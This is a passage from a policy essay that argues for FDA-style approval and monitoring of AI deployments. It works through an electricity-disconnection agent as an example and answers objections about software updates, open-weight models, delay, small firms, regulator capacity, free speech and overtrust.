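For disconnections, the developer cites its 1.2 million cases and the success of the checking program. But a supplier can correct a bad repayment plan the next day, while a household that loses its heating in winter may suffer permanent harm. The checking program compares plans with bills, so it can't detect whether someone in the home relies on medical equipment.

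The 300 past cases are relevant but far too few. Even if the system made no errors in them, by the rule of three its true error rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. That would mean 100 wrongful disconnections a month, compared with 20 by staff.

The authority refuses the request and states what evidence would change its mind. For a month, the agent would recommend disconnections while staff continued to decide. Independent reviewers would then determine the right decision in each of the 10,000 cases. The agent would pass if it had made no more than 12 wrongful recommendations, which would make the authority about 95 per cent confident that it was better than staff. An agent with the same error rate as staff would have only a 4 per cent chance of passing, while one with a quarter of that rate would almost certainly pass. The review would be most of the work, because the reviewers would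 have to find out the circumstances of 10,000 households.

### Objections and replies

AI developers may change their software every week, and no authority could examine every update. Most updates should go through a change plan like those the FDA accepts for AI devices. The developer would compare each update with the version the authority last approved, so small losses could not add up unnoticed. New versions of a general assistant, which has thousands of uses, would need broader testing and a longer wait.

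It is also hard to control what people do with a tool once they have it, as off-label prescribing shows. A manufacturer loses control of a pill when the patient buys it, but most advanced AI runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can block a tool, limit the length of a task or close an account. Limits on what people use the system for remain the hardest to enforce. Carpenter and Ezell add that drug regulation relies on licensed doctors and courts to control how people use approved products, and that comparable institutions for AI are at an early stage.

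Open-weight models are a more serious problem because anyone can download them, remove the safeguards and run them privately. Publishing the weights is the widest expansion possible. It is also the only one that nobody can reverse, because the developer can't recall the copies. The authority should judge such a release on tests of the model without its safeguards. The rule would still not stop foreign developers who ignore it, or cover models that are already public. But it could bind an electricity supplier that wanted to use one of these models, because the supplier could lose its business by breaking the rule.

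Delay can also do harm. Two years before his study of cars, Peltzman argued that the cost of the delays caused by the 1962 drug amendments was far greater than the benefit, according to Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences*. In the electricity example, for each month the authority spends on the ten-supplier request, customers experience about 120 serious errors that the agent would have avoided. The authority should therefore decide quickly when a good record already exists, and a legal deadline would help. It can take longer over disconnections, because the evidence doesn't yet show that the agent would do better than staff.

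Approval could also favour large firms, since they can more easily afford tests and lawyers. The Ada Lovelace Institute acknowledges this risk and recommends lighter requirements and practical support for smaller firms. Tying the required evidence to a system's scope helps, because a start-up with 500 customers and no dangerous tools would need to show very little. But a small company with a dangerous system should have to meet the full requirements. A common rule may even help careful companies of any size, because their competitors would also have to wait for evidence.

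Regulators would also need expertise that is now mostly inside AI companies, so they might come to depend on the companies they oversee. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggests charging the industry fees and funding the regulator at the same level as regulators in other safety-critical fields. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has more than 1,000 staff, and the country's nuclear regulator has around 700. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA acquired its powers over decades. In 1906 Congress let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but companies did not yet need permission to sell them.

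An AI regulator could likewise start with deployments where it can count errors, such as the electricity agent. But the worst harms may happen while the regulator is still learning, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge. There are also no established indicators of catastrophic risk. Until there are, the regulator would have to keep the scope of the most dangerous systems narrow, knowing that this would sometimes be a mistake.

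American courts might not allow some of these limits. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval for tools that generate speech resembles an unconstitutional restraint on speech before publication. It recommends voluntary testing, shared standards and rapid responses to specific threats instead. Court rulings on off-label promotion suggest that this objection could succeed against a rule on what a chatbot may say. It seems weaker against a rule on whether an agent may use passwords, move money or cut off electricity, because these are actions rather than speech.

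Finally, approval may make people trust a system too much. PreventionWeb's *Flood-risk classifications can drive risky development* describes how American developers build just outside official flood zones, where construction is cheaper and buyers assume they are safe, although these areas can still flood. AI developers might similarly keep their systems just inside a limit, and customers might treat an approved system as harmless. Each approval should therefore list what the developer did not test, in words a customer can understand.

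Permission to widen an AI system's use should expire unless the developer supplies the follow-up evidence it promised. Companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies on drugs the FDA approved in 2008 five years after approval, according to research that Carpenter and Ezell cite. If permission lapsed automatically, the developer would have a strong reason to finish the work, and the authority would not have to prove harm before acting.
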